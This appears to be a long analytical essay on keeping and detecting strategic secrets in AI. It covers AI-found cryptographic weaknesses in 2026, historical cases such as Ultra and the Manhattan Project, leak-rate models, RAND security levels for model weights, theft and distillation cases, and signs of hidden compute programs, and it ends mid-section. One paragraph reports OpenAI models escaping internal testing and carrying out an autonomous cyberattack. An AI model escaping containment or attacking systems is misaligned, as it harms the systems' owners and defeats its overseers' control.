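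Anthropic published a different cryptographic discovery on the same day. Its models had found a new theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic had shown the work to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it. The attack would need a quantum computer and far more computing power than anyone could assemble, so it threatened no system in use. Many people still assumed that the warnings of the following days were about this attack.

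On 2 December the US government issued two warnings of differing urgency. In a joint statement with two other cybersecurity bodies, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their migration immediately. Eight large technology companies endorsed the call to migrate. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti said such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

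Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was more alarming. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that Prince wrote that his company had been briefed, called the matter "a big deal", and said people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves could be at risk. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

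The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports him saying that his agency learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He expected the discovery to remain a matter for national security agencies and saw no danger to people's bank accounts. NIST, the American body that sets civilian encryption standards, promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods but did not name any that were affected.

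In their statement on the 5th, Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms either. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and said they had restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

The NSA is reportedly considering permanent rules. According to Reuters' sources, people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency might get to see any significant codebreaking result first. Companies might also have to stop their customers from using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

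### Why officials revealed part of the secret

Britain kept its breaking of Enigma secret throughout the war, whereas American officials announced within months that some of the world's encryption was weaker than people thought. They have not fully explained that decision, but three differences from Ultra probably account for much of it.

The most important difference from Ultra is that Americans rely on the same encryption mathematics as everyone else, whereas British forces did not use Enigma. The United States therefore cannot leave a weakness in a common public-key method unfixed without exposing its own companies, hospitals and contractors.

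The two companies had also found the weaknesses separately. If two laboratories can find them within a few months of each other, a third probably can soon. The companies hinted at this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". The British at Bletchley, by contrast, had little reason to fear that another country would break Enigma and use it against them.

The third difference is that a replacement already existed. NIST had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and Whitehouse said that about 70 percent of British internet traffic used post-quantum encryption. Officials could therefore advise people to migrate without explaining what was wrong. Without a replacement, a warning would have caused alarm and helped attackers while protecting no one.

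Officials could have used quantum computers as a cover story for the new urgency and never mentioned AI. By December that story would have been hard to sustain, because rumours were circulating and *The Information* was reporting OpenAI's pause. VandeHei says the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected.

The warning may have hurt American intelligence. China's national standard for public-key encryption, SM2, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. If the weakness affects curves of that size in general, which nobody has confirmed, the NSA has given China a reason to replace encryption that the NSA might have been able to read. But new encryption would protect only China's future messages, and any agency that has stored old Chinese traffic could still decrypt it. Disclosure therefore hurts a modern codebreaking agency less than it would have hurt Bletchley, where most decrypts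 lost their value quickly.

Publishing everything would have been much more dangerous, because the 90 days' notice customary for software flaws is far too short for a migration that takes years. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, defends waiting as a responsible way to communicate about such discoveries. But as Soghoian understands it, people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He says this leaves everyone else to guess and may push them into rushed upgrades that break important systems.

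Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it found them years ago and kept them for its own use, the world lost time it could have spent on an orderly migration. He thinks the Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA did know of the attack. In 2015 the agency removed P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve, from its list of approved methods for secret information. It restored RSA at a key length that experts considered about as strong as P-256, and advised suppliers who had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. The NSA said it made these changes because quantum computers were coming. Wang replies that a quantum computer would break RSA too, and that no quantum computer in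 2015 was remotely able to break either RSA or elliptic curves.

This is suggestive, but the NSA's explanation isn't absurd. Suppliers already had RSA in their products, and they would have wasted money by moving to elliptic curves and then moving again. Whitehouse also called the discovery "new", although he might not know what the NSA had found earlier, or be free to say. If Wang is right, the secret lasted at least eleven years.

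### What a warning without details gives away

Rivals learned from the public warnings that AI models can find a serious weakness in cryptography in use today. As with the atomic bomb, that knowledge alone makes searching for such weaknesses more worthwhile. The warnings also gave some clues about where to look.

Valsorda (2026) analyzed these clues within hours in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, which singles out the common 256-bit curves. It did not single out RSA and accepted larger RSA keys as a temporary measure. It also mentioned no sudden progress in building quantum computers, so the attack probably runs on ordinary computers. Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security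 writer, then said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of these curves, was broken.

None of this is confirmed. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA doesn't call any of the listed algorithms broken in its guidance, and that none of them was approved for national security systems. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm it doesn't recommend isn't necessarily insecure. But Valsorda's reading explains more of the evidence, including the sudden urgency and the *Financial Times*' report that the findings do not break 2,048-bit RSA.

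Even if he is right, "broken" could mean several things. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 11 trillion years. If a new method took 2<sup>100</sup> steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need 40,000 years. At 2<sup>80</sup> steps, it would need two weeks. Valsorda takes the phrase "immediate and widespread" to mean that the attack may be barely practical and that few organisations could afford it. That would fit Whitehouse's remark about national security, but neither man published a number.

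A rival who accepts Valsorda's reading can search much more efficiently. If a laboratory had been dividing its computing power equally among ten cryptographic problems, it could now devote ten times as much to the most likely one. It still wouldn't know the method, and the history of SHA suggests that finding one could take years. The 1995 change showed everyone exactly which part of the design was weak, yet outsiders took three years to publish an attack. With 2026 models, the search might take much less time.

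Google's researchers proved more in March while revealing less about their method. They published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the quantum circuits behind their estimate for elliptic curves. Such a proof lets anyone check that a statement is true without learning why, so readers could confirm that Google had circuits of the stated size but couldn't copy them. Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to do something similar, but a checkable proof would require them to disclose which algorithm was weak and by how much, which they have chosen to withhold.

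### The argument over restricting research

Soghoian expects the NSA's proposed rules to fail. He told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies could freely do the research that Americans could not. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) takes a more moderate position. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports disclosing discoveries carefully and coordinating closely with security agencies. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries may make the same discoveries and because people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it.

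In a podcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results. OpenAI has a lot to gain from good relations with the government, but it is also giving up some freedom. The joint statement puts the company on both sides of the argument, because it cites Goldwasser's case against slowing research but also promises safeguards to stop models from developing new attacks.

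Soghoian is right that no government can own a theorem, and outsiders eventually found the secret in every case in the table above. But the NSA may only need a delay. If restrictions kept a usable attack from China until mid-2027, they would protect the companies that plan to finish migrating by then. They would do much less for agencies with deadlines in 2030 or later, and they would protect messages China has already recorded only if the delay lasted until the contents no longer needed to be secret.

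A pause also reduces the risk of theft, because work that a company never does can't be stolen. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the American work and use it to advance its own. A rival that has to discover an attack independently is worse off than one that can copy it from a company's servers. Soghoian's argument doesn't apply here because it covers only what foreign researchers can find for themselves.

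The pause has drawbacks, though. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. It may also keep defenders from learning how far the weaknesses extend. The NSA is recommending RSA and larger elliptic curves as temporary measures, but the people best able to check whether these are safe are the ones it has asked to stop. A small team working with the agency could do some of that checking, but without the outside experts who normally test such conclusions. A clearance requirement would also exclude many foreign cryptographers, and might bar some from seeing their own work.

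In the 1990s the US government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption. That failure is a limited guide to AI, because anyone with a home computer could write and share encryption software, whereas only a few companies can train and run the most capable AI models. The NSA can plausibly restrain three American companies for a while, but not their Chinese competitors, so the case for a pause is much stronger while important systems are still migrating than it would be afterwards.

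## Whether large organizations can keep strategic secrets

Whether a large organisation can keep a secret depends on whom it is hiding it from. Britain kept Ultra from Germany throughout the war and from the public until 1974, but failed to keep it from the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, a British civil servant who was spying for Moscow, joined Bletchley Park in 1942. He smuggled out decrypts of messages between senior German commanders and passed them to his Soviet contact in London. The decrypts may have helped the Soviet army at the Battle of Kursk in the summer of 1943.

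The British had been telling Moscow that the intelligence they shared from Ultra came from German officers through Switzerland. Cairncross was handing over the decrypts themselves, so the cover story can't have fooled Soviet intelligence for long. Ultra survived the leak because the Soviet Union was also fighting Germany and had no reason to tell the Germans.

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, was also better hidden from some people than from others. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, yet its leaders hid it from the American public and told only a few members of Congress what its funding was for. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. By then Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the project, including Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Hall, a physicist who arrived at Los Alamos at 18, gave the Soviets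 a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

Stalin's government therefore knew more about the bomb than most of Congress did. Measures that keep a secret out of the newspapers may do little to stop an intelligence service, which needs only one or two well-placed sources and has good reason not to reveal what it learns. The Americans did not identify Fuchs until 1949.

### How long a shared secret lasts

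Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but the formula applies equally well to real secrets. Let *N* be the number of people who know, *p* the chance that any one of them gives the secret away in a year, and *t* the number of years. The chance that the secret has come out by then is

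L = 1 − e<sup>−φt</sup>, where φ = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

The term (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> is the chance that everyone stays quiet for a year, so φ is the chance that at least one person doesn't. Grimes treats φ as a steady yearly rate of exposure. For 10,000 people and a *p* of 4.09 in a million, φ is about 0.04. Over 30 years, φ*t* is 1.2 and the chance of exposure is 70 percent.

Those numbers are close to Bletchley's. It had nearly 9,000 staff in 1945, and its secret lasted another 29 years. On this model, keeping Ultra secret for that long took some luck, but not an amazing amount.

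Grimes estimated leak rates from three American scandals. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of leaking by the date it was exposed, and calculated the rate from that.

| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
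| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest rate to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. The formula gives very different results for the lowest and highest rates.

| People who know | Exposed within 2 years | Exposed within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% to 5% | 1% to 52% |
| 1,000 | 1% to 35% | 12% to over 99% |
| 10,000 | 8% to 84% | 70% to over 99% |

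The two-year column is more relevant to AI, because a lead may not last much longer than two years even if nobody talks. At the highest rate, a group the size of Bletchley would have had an even chance of exposure within about nine months, so that rate is clearly too high for Ultra.

The formula has serious faults. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes estimated his leak rates only from secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Grimes accepts that this may make his rates too high. But he also counted everyone at the NSA as knowing about PRISM, which makes the rate too low, and he thinks this effect is larger. There is no good way to tell from three cases whether he is right. Ultra can't settle the question either, because its long secrecy is the reason people study it.

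It is hard to count the people who know a secret, even with good records. If all 130,000 Manhattan Project workers counted as knowing the secret, Grimes's lowest rate would imply a 71 percent chance of exposure in three years. But *Life* magazine estimated in 1945 that only a few dozen people had understood the whole project, and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. With 1,000 people, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

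Grimes also assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen points out that people often ignore leaks or don't believe them. Doctors had published findings from the Tuskegee study in medical journals for years before it became a scandal, and Bertrand's book about Enigma attracted little attention outside France.

The model treats each person's decision to talk each year as independent of everyone else's. But colleagues share managers, rules and opinions about whether their work is right, so their willingness to talk probably rises and falls together. Suppose the yearly risk of exposure averages 4 percent across organisations, but half of them never leak and the other half have a risk of 8 percent. Then 55 percent of them would keep a secret for 30 years, compared with 30 percent if they all had the average risk. An organisation that has already kept a secret for a decade is also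 more likely than average to be one that never leaks.

*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the formula for groups that change in size but left the results for constant groups unchanged.

The model's biggest fault for strategic secrets is that it leaves out espionage. Grimes was asking when the public would find out, and neither Cairncross nor Hall told the public anything. At least four people on the Manhattan Project spied for the Soviet Union. Even if we count every construction worker, that is about 10 spies per million workers per year over three years, or two and a half times Grimes's lowest leak rate. If we count only the thousand or so people who knew what the project was about, the rate is more than 300 times his lowest. The Soviet Union was unusually good at recruiting idealists in the 1940s, so another country might do worse today. Still, a government that used Grimes's rate to estimate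 the risk of spying would probably greatly underestimate it.

### What helps an organisation keep a secret

Dividing a secret into compartments reduces *N*, because each person knows only what the job requires. At Grimes's lowest rate, cutting the number who know from 10,000 to 1,000 lowers the 30-year risk from 70 percent to 12 percent. Bletchley and the Manhattan Project both divided their work this way. Thousands of workers at Oak Ridge, where the project separated uranium, did not learn what their work was for until they heard the news of Hiroshima.

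But withholding information from staff can endanger them and slow their work. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium without realising that too much in one place could start a chain reaction, until Los Alamos sent people to explain. At Los Alamos, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists discussed each other's problems. The meetings helped the work, but Fuchs attended them, and they also helped him spy.

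A shared purpose makes people less willing to talk, and few purposes have been clearer than defeating Nazi Germany. But a strong sense of mission can also produce determined leakers, if they have a different idea of what the mission requires. Hall later explained that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, and Cairncross could tell himself that he was helping an ally against the same enemy.

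Legal penalties are a more ordinary deterrent. Bletchley's staff signed the Official Secrets Act and knew they could go to prison. But a trial can reveal the secrets it is meant to protect. American investigators knew about Hall from Venona and never prosecuted him, because doing so would have meant disclosing in court that they were reading Soviet telegrams. Britain never prosecuted Cairncross either. The law also does little to stop someone who works out the secret independently. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on public sources, and the government dropped the case when other publications printed similar material.

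Staff turnover seems to make a secret harder to keep, because more people learn it and carry it elsewhere. It is much more dangerous when the people who leave go to work for a rival. Bletchley lost most of its staff within months of the war's end, yet thousands of them said nothing for decades. They had left for universities, offices and homes, where nobody had any use for knowing how to break Enigma.

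A secret is also easier to keep if the organisation can use the results without explaining where they came from. A general could act on a decrypt and make a reconnaissance flight appear to be the source, whereas the first use of the atomic bomb revealed its existence to the world. Even with good cover, suspicion can build up.

Companies usually have customers and investors to impress, which gives them a reason to talk about their achievements that Bletchley didn't have. Wanting to keep useful methods from competitors can weaken that incentive. IBM hid differential cryptanalysis for about as long as the NSA wanted it to. But IBM could sell computers without mentioning the technique, while an AI developer can hardly sell a model without telling people how good it is.

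### AI developers in 2025 and 2026

AI developers do badly on most of these conditions, and worst on turnover. According to Contrary Research, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so two of the leading developers began with much of the same knowledge. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them packages worth more than $100 million. California, where many of the developers are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. A company can sue a former employee for taking documents, as Elon Musk's xAI did in August 2025 when an engineer accepted a job at OpenAI, but people who leave still remember which experiments failed.

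Suppose 500 researchers know an important method, 10 percent of them leave each year, and a fifth of those who leave join a direct rival. The rival then hires ten people a year who know the method. If each has a 5 percent chance of revealing it, the rival has a 40 percent chance of learning it within a year. At Grimes's lowest rate, the same 500 people have a 0.2 percent chance of exposing the method to the public in a year. Apart from Grimes's rate, I chose these numbers for illustration, but they show how little public leaks may matter compared with researchers moving to rivals.

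Resignations over safety are a different sort of leak. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 over the risks of AI, after three years researching the first and largest stage of training, initially at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Someone who resigns for this reason wants people to know about a danger, and can usually describe it without explaining how to train a model. Such a warning would do little to help a rival copy a secret system, but it could easily reveal that the system exists. Since January 2026, California law has also protected employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Such an employee might report a very capable model that the company was hiding.

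Developers also depend on foreign researchers, and a foreign government may be able to put pressure on those researchers' relatives at home. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, about as many as in the United States. A developer that excluded these people would lose much of its talent. Excluding them would also be a crude way to find spies, since Fuchs was a refugee from Germany but Hall came from New York and Cairncross from Scotland.

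Investors have the right to know some of what a developer might prefer to hide. Before selling shares to the public, an American company must file a prospectus, called an S-1, that describes its business and risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 filing that its own technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

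A rival can learn a lot about strategy and scale from such a document, but almost nothing about how to train a model. A listed company doesn't have to announce every breakthrough, but it can't mislead investors about one, and people who know of an important result can't legally trade the shares until it is announced. That makes a large secret awkward for a company whose employees own stock, because a sudden ban on selling would make people wonder why.

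Other companies' filings can also reveal information about a developer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 filings naming Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, when Anthropic itself had filed none. Many of these probably mention it only in passing, as a supplier or a competitor. But a developer can't control what its landlords, chip suppliers and investors have to disclose, and a rival might infer a hidden program partly from those disclosures.

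Some leaks involve no disloyalty. In March 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, *Fortune* found a draft announcement of the model in files that the company had accidentally left open to the public. Days later, Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, which is about half a million lines long.

Unlike Enigma decrypts, AI systems can also reveal themselves through their actions. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the attack after escaping internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). A company that wants to hide a model therefore has to control what the model does as well as what its staff say.

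### Results, methods and weights

An AI developer may be hiding a result (such as a model's new capability), the method it used to build the model, or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. One of these secrets can leak without the others.

A result is the easiest secret to give away, because one sentence can reveal it. After months of silence about the cryptographic weaknesses that AI found in 2026, their existence became public in about two weeks through rumours and reporting, though the methods stayed secret.

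AI methods can be easy to leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that some of the most valuable ideas in AI are also among the simplest. Someone could reveal one in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Methods also exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, so a company can't lock them all in one place.

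The RAND team consulted 20 experts, who worried most about human spying and careless talk. They considered former employees a feasible source even for an amateur with a $1,000 budget.

A stolen method can be worth more than a stolen model, because the thief can keep using it in new models. The RAND team cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, an almost threefold gain each year. At that pace, a rival with a third of the leader's computing power could roughly make up the difference by stealing a year's worth of improvements. It would still need enough skilled people, computers and data to use them.

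A model's weights are much harder to carry out in someone's head than a training trick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy that in a little over two days at ten megabytes a second. If the company limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take about 230 days, giving the company far more time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from memorising a training trick. But a thief who gets the weights can run the model immediately, without repeating the research, and may also be able to work out some of the methods from them.

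### Security against theft

In 2024, RAND set out five levels of security for AI model weights, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended the levels to cover methods.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
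| 3 | Criminal groups, or insiders with fewer resources but better access | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable agencies in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Developers don't publish full assessments of their security. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. This is one person's estimate, and security may have improved since. If the estimate is still about right, a major intelligence agency that made a serious effort could probably steal a leading model.

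The companies' policies are consistent with it. Anthropic says its ASL-3 standards, which it first applied to a model in May 2025, aim partly to protect weights from theft. The standards include limits on outgoing traffic, but Anthropic did not design the standards to stop the most capable states or the most sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended roughly RAND's level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. That recommendation isn't evidence that anyone has reached either level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first version of a detailed standard for level 5, was published only in May 2026.

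RAND's scale may also come to underestimate small teams. It measures attackers by people and money, but models that can find zero-days let a small team do work that once needed a large one.

The best-known leaks of model weights came from people who had legitimate access. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. These cases are weak evidence of how often intelligence agencies steal weights, because neither the agency nor the victim would have much reason to announce a theft.

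The theft of methods is better documented. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software while secretly working with Chinese companies. He pasted the contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not notice for months. A jury convicted him in January 2026. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal message forum and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of the breach from the *New York Times* more than a year later.

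Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and others hide their models' full reasoning partly to make distillation harder. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Xint found a flaw that let them move OpenAI's reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper. A covert lead would be safer from distillation than a public one, because rivals can't collect answers from a model that is never released.

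Much stronger security is possible, but it would change what working at an AI company is like. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list strict rules on foreign travel, checks on people leaving secure areas, and giving different employees different false details to trace leaks. At level 5, they add security clearances, a ban on remote work, and on-site living quarters. They also want to limit each person to at most one of the most sensitive compartments, though AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Some of these measures would probably require government help.

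The experts they consulted mostly agreed on the basic precautions but disagreed about whether the stricter ones were worthwhile. Los Alamos used many of the stricter measures, including on-site housing, and also censored residents' mail. At least three people working there still passed information to the Soviet Union.

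## Inferring a hidden program from outside

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov worked out, without help from spies, that other countries were probably trying to build an atomic bomb. Two years earlier he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Now in military service, he searched foreign journals for the latest work on fission, the splitting of atoms. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. He concluded that the research had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

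The physicists might have stopped publishing for an innocent reason, such as a move to other war work. The Soviet Union had suspended its own nuclear research for that reason in 1941, and a foreigner who noticed the gap in Soviet journals could have wrongly concluded that Stalin was building a bomb. But the American silence began in 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war, so Flyorov had good reason to reject the innocent explanation. American physicists had in fact agreed to withhold their papers on fission.

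The missing papers couldn't show Flyorov how large the secret projects were. After the war he joined a Soviet mission to Germany that found the German project had not advanced very far, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The American project had built the bomb, yet both projects had led to the same absence of published papers.

It is unclear whether Stalin saw Flyorov's letter. Soviet intelligence had also obtained, almost certainly from John Cairncross, a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, according to The New York Review of Books' review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the British had planted the information. Flyorov's reasoning was a useful check on that fear, because Britain could forge a report much more easily than it could remove two years of papers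 from American journals.

### Iraq before 1991 and in 2003

Iraq hid a large nuclear program throughout the 1980s. It had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and international inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. At other sites it enriched uranium with calutrons, enormous electromagnetic machines that the Manhattan Project had used and the United States had abandoned long before as wasteful. Western governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but badly underestimated how much it had built.

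David Kay, who led inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, described how Iraq had disguised its plant at Tarmiya. The plant had no security fence, and its electricity came through buried cables from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away. Inspectors discovered the extent of the program only after Iraq's defeat, with help from a defector.

In 2002 American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake and reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. A main piece of evidence was Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for artillery rockets. After the invasion in 2003, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and never restarted it.

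The first mistake contributed to the second. Analysts who remembered how much they had missed before 1991 tended to assume that any lack of evidence meant Iraq had become better at hiding. Once they reasoned that way, Iraq could do almost nothing to persuade them that it had no program.

### How much a sign is worth

The tubes misled the CIA because Iraq had an innocent use for them. A sign is valuable only if it appears much more often with a real program than without one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has a hidden program, and then sees a sign that appears in 60 percent of real programs and 10 percent of innocent cases. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 50 would have a program, and 30 of those would show the sign. Of the 950 innocent rivals, 95 would show it too. The chance that a rival showing the sign has a program is therefore

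30 / (30 + 95) = 24%

The sign makes a program much more likely, but the rival still probably doesn't have one. The analyst starts with odds of 1 to 19 and multiplies them by 6, because the sign is six times as common when there is a program as when there isn't. That gives odds of 6 to 19, or a probability of 24%. Each further independent sign of the same strength multiplies the odds by 6 again.

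| What the analyst has seen | Chance of a hidden program |
|---|---|
| Nothing either way | 5% |
| One sign | 24% |
| Two independent signs | 65% |
| Three independent signs | 92% |
| A search for one sign that found nothing | 2.3% |

Two signs are independent in this sense if seeing one makes the other more likely only by making a hidden program more likely. If the second sign repeats the first, the chance of a program stays at 24 percent. If the second sign, once the analyst has seen the first, is only one and a half times as likely with a program as without one, the chance rises to 32 percent. American claims in 2003 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories appeared in many reports but rested largely on one informant, who later admitted lying.

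This matters for AI because many of the physical signs have the same cause. Heavy power use, cooling towers and a new substation all come from having a large data centre, so an analyst who has seen one of them learns little from the others about whether anything secret is happening inside. Cankaya's *Are you secretly training AI?* argues that a developer might mask any one sign of a large training operation but that the combination would still reveal it. That is a good argument about finding data centres, but it helps little with detecting secret work inside them.

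A rival can also hide or fake the signs. If rivals hid the sign in the example so well that only 20 percent of real programs showed it, an analyst who saw it should raise the estimate from 5 percent to only 9.5 percent, and an analyst who looked and found nothing should lower it to only 4.5 percent. If instead 30 percent of rivals without a program showed the sign, perhaps because they wanted to look stronger than they were, seeing it would again raise the estimate to only 9.5 percent. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* suggests that China may combine the two approaches in AI, concealing both its weaknesses and its strengths.

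### Chips, power and heat

Buying chips is one of the hardest parts of a large AI program to hide, because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. The paper cites Epoch AI, a research group that has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

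A million missing chips would be enough for a very large secret program, though many of them probably belong to small, ordinary owners. Smuggling is one way to get chips without an obvious buyer. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. The smugglers used foreign shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to the CNAS (2025) working paper behind the estimate. The wide range shows how poorly outsiders can count hidden purchases. A country that makes its own chips is even harder to track because it doesn't need to buy them abroad.

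Running the chips takes a great deal of electricity. Researchers often measure computing power in H100s, after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, roughly the average use of 100,000 American homes. A state could generate that much power off the public grid, as the reactors on some aircraft carriers do. Even on the grid, heavy use around the clock doesn't prove that a building is a data centre, because some factories and refrigerated warehouses have the same pattern.

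Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, smaller sites have less distinctive cooling equipment.

| Size in H100s | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
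| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

These signs will probably weaken. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing a chip does per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, work that takes 130 megawatts today would take about 12 in five years. But leading developers would probably be using far more computing by then, so a program of that size might not be much of a threat.

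### What satellite images can measure

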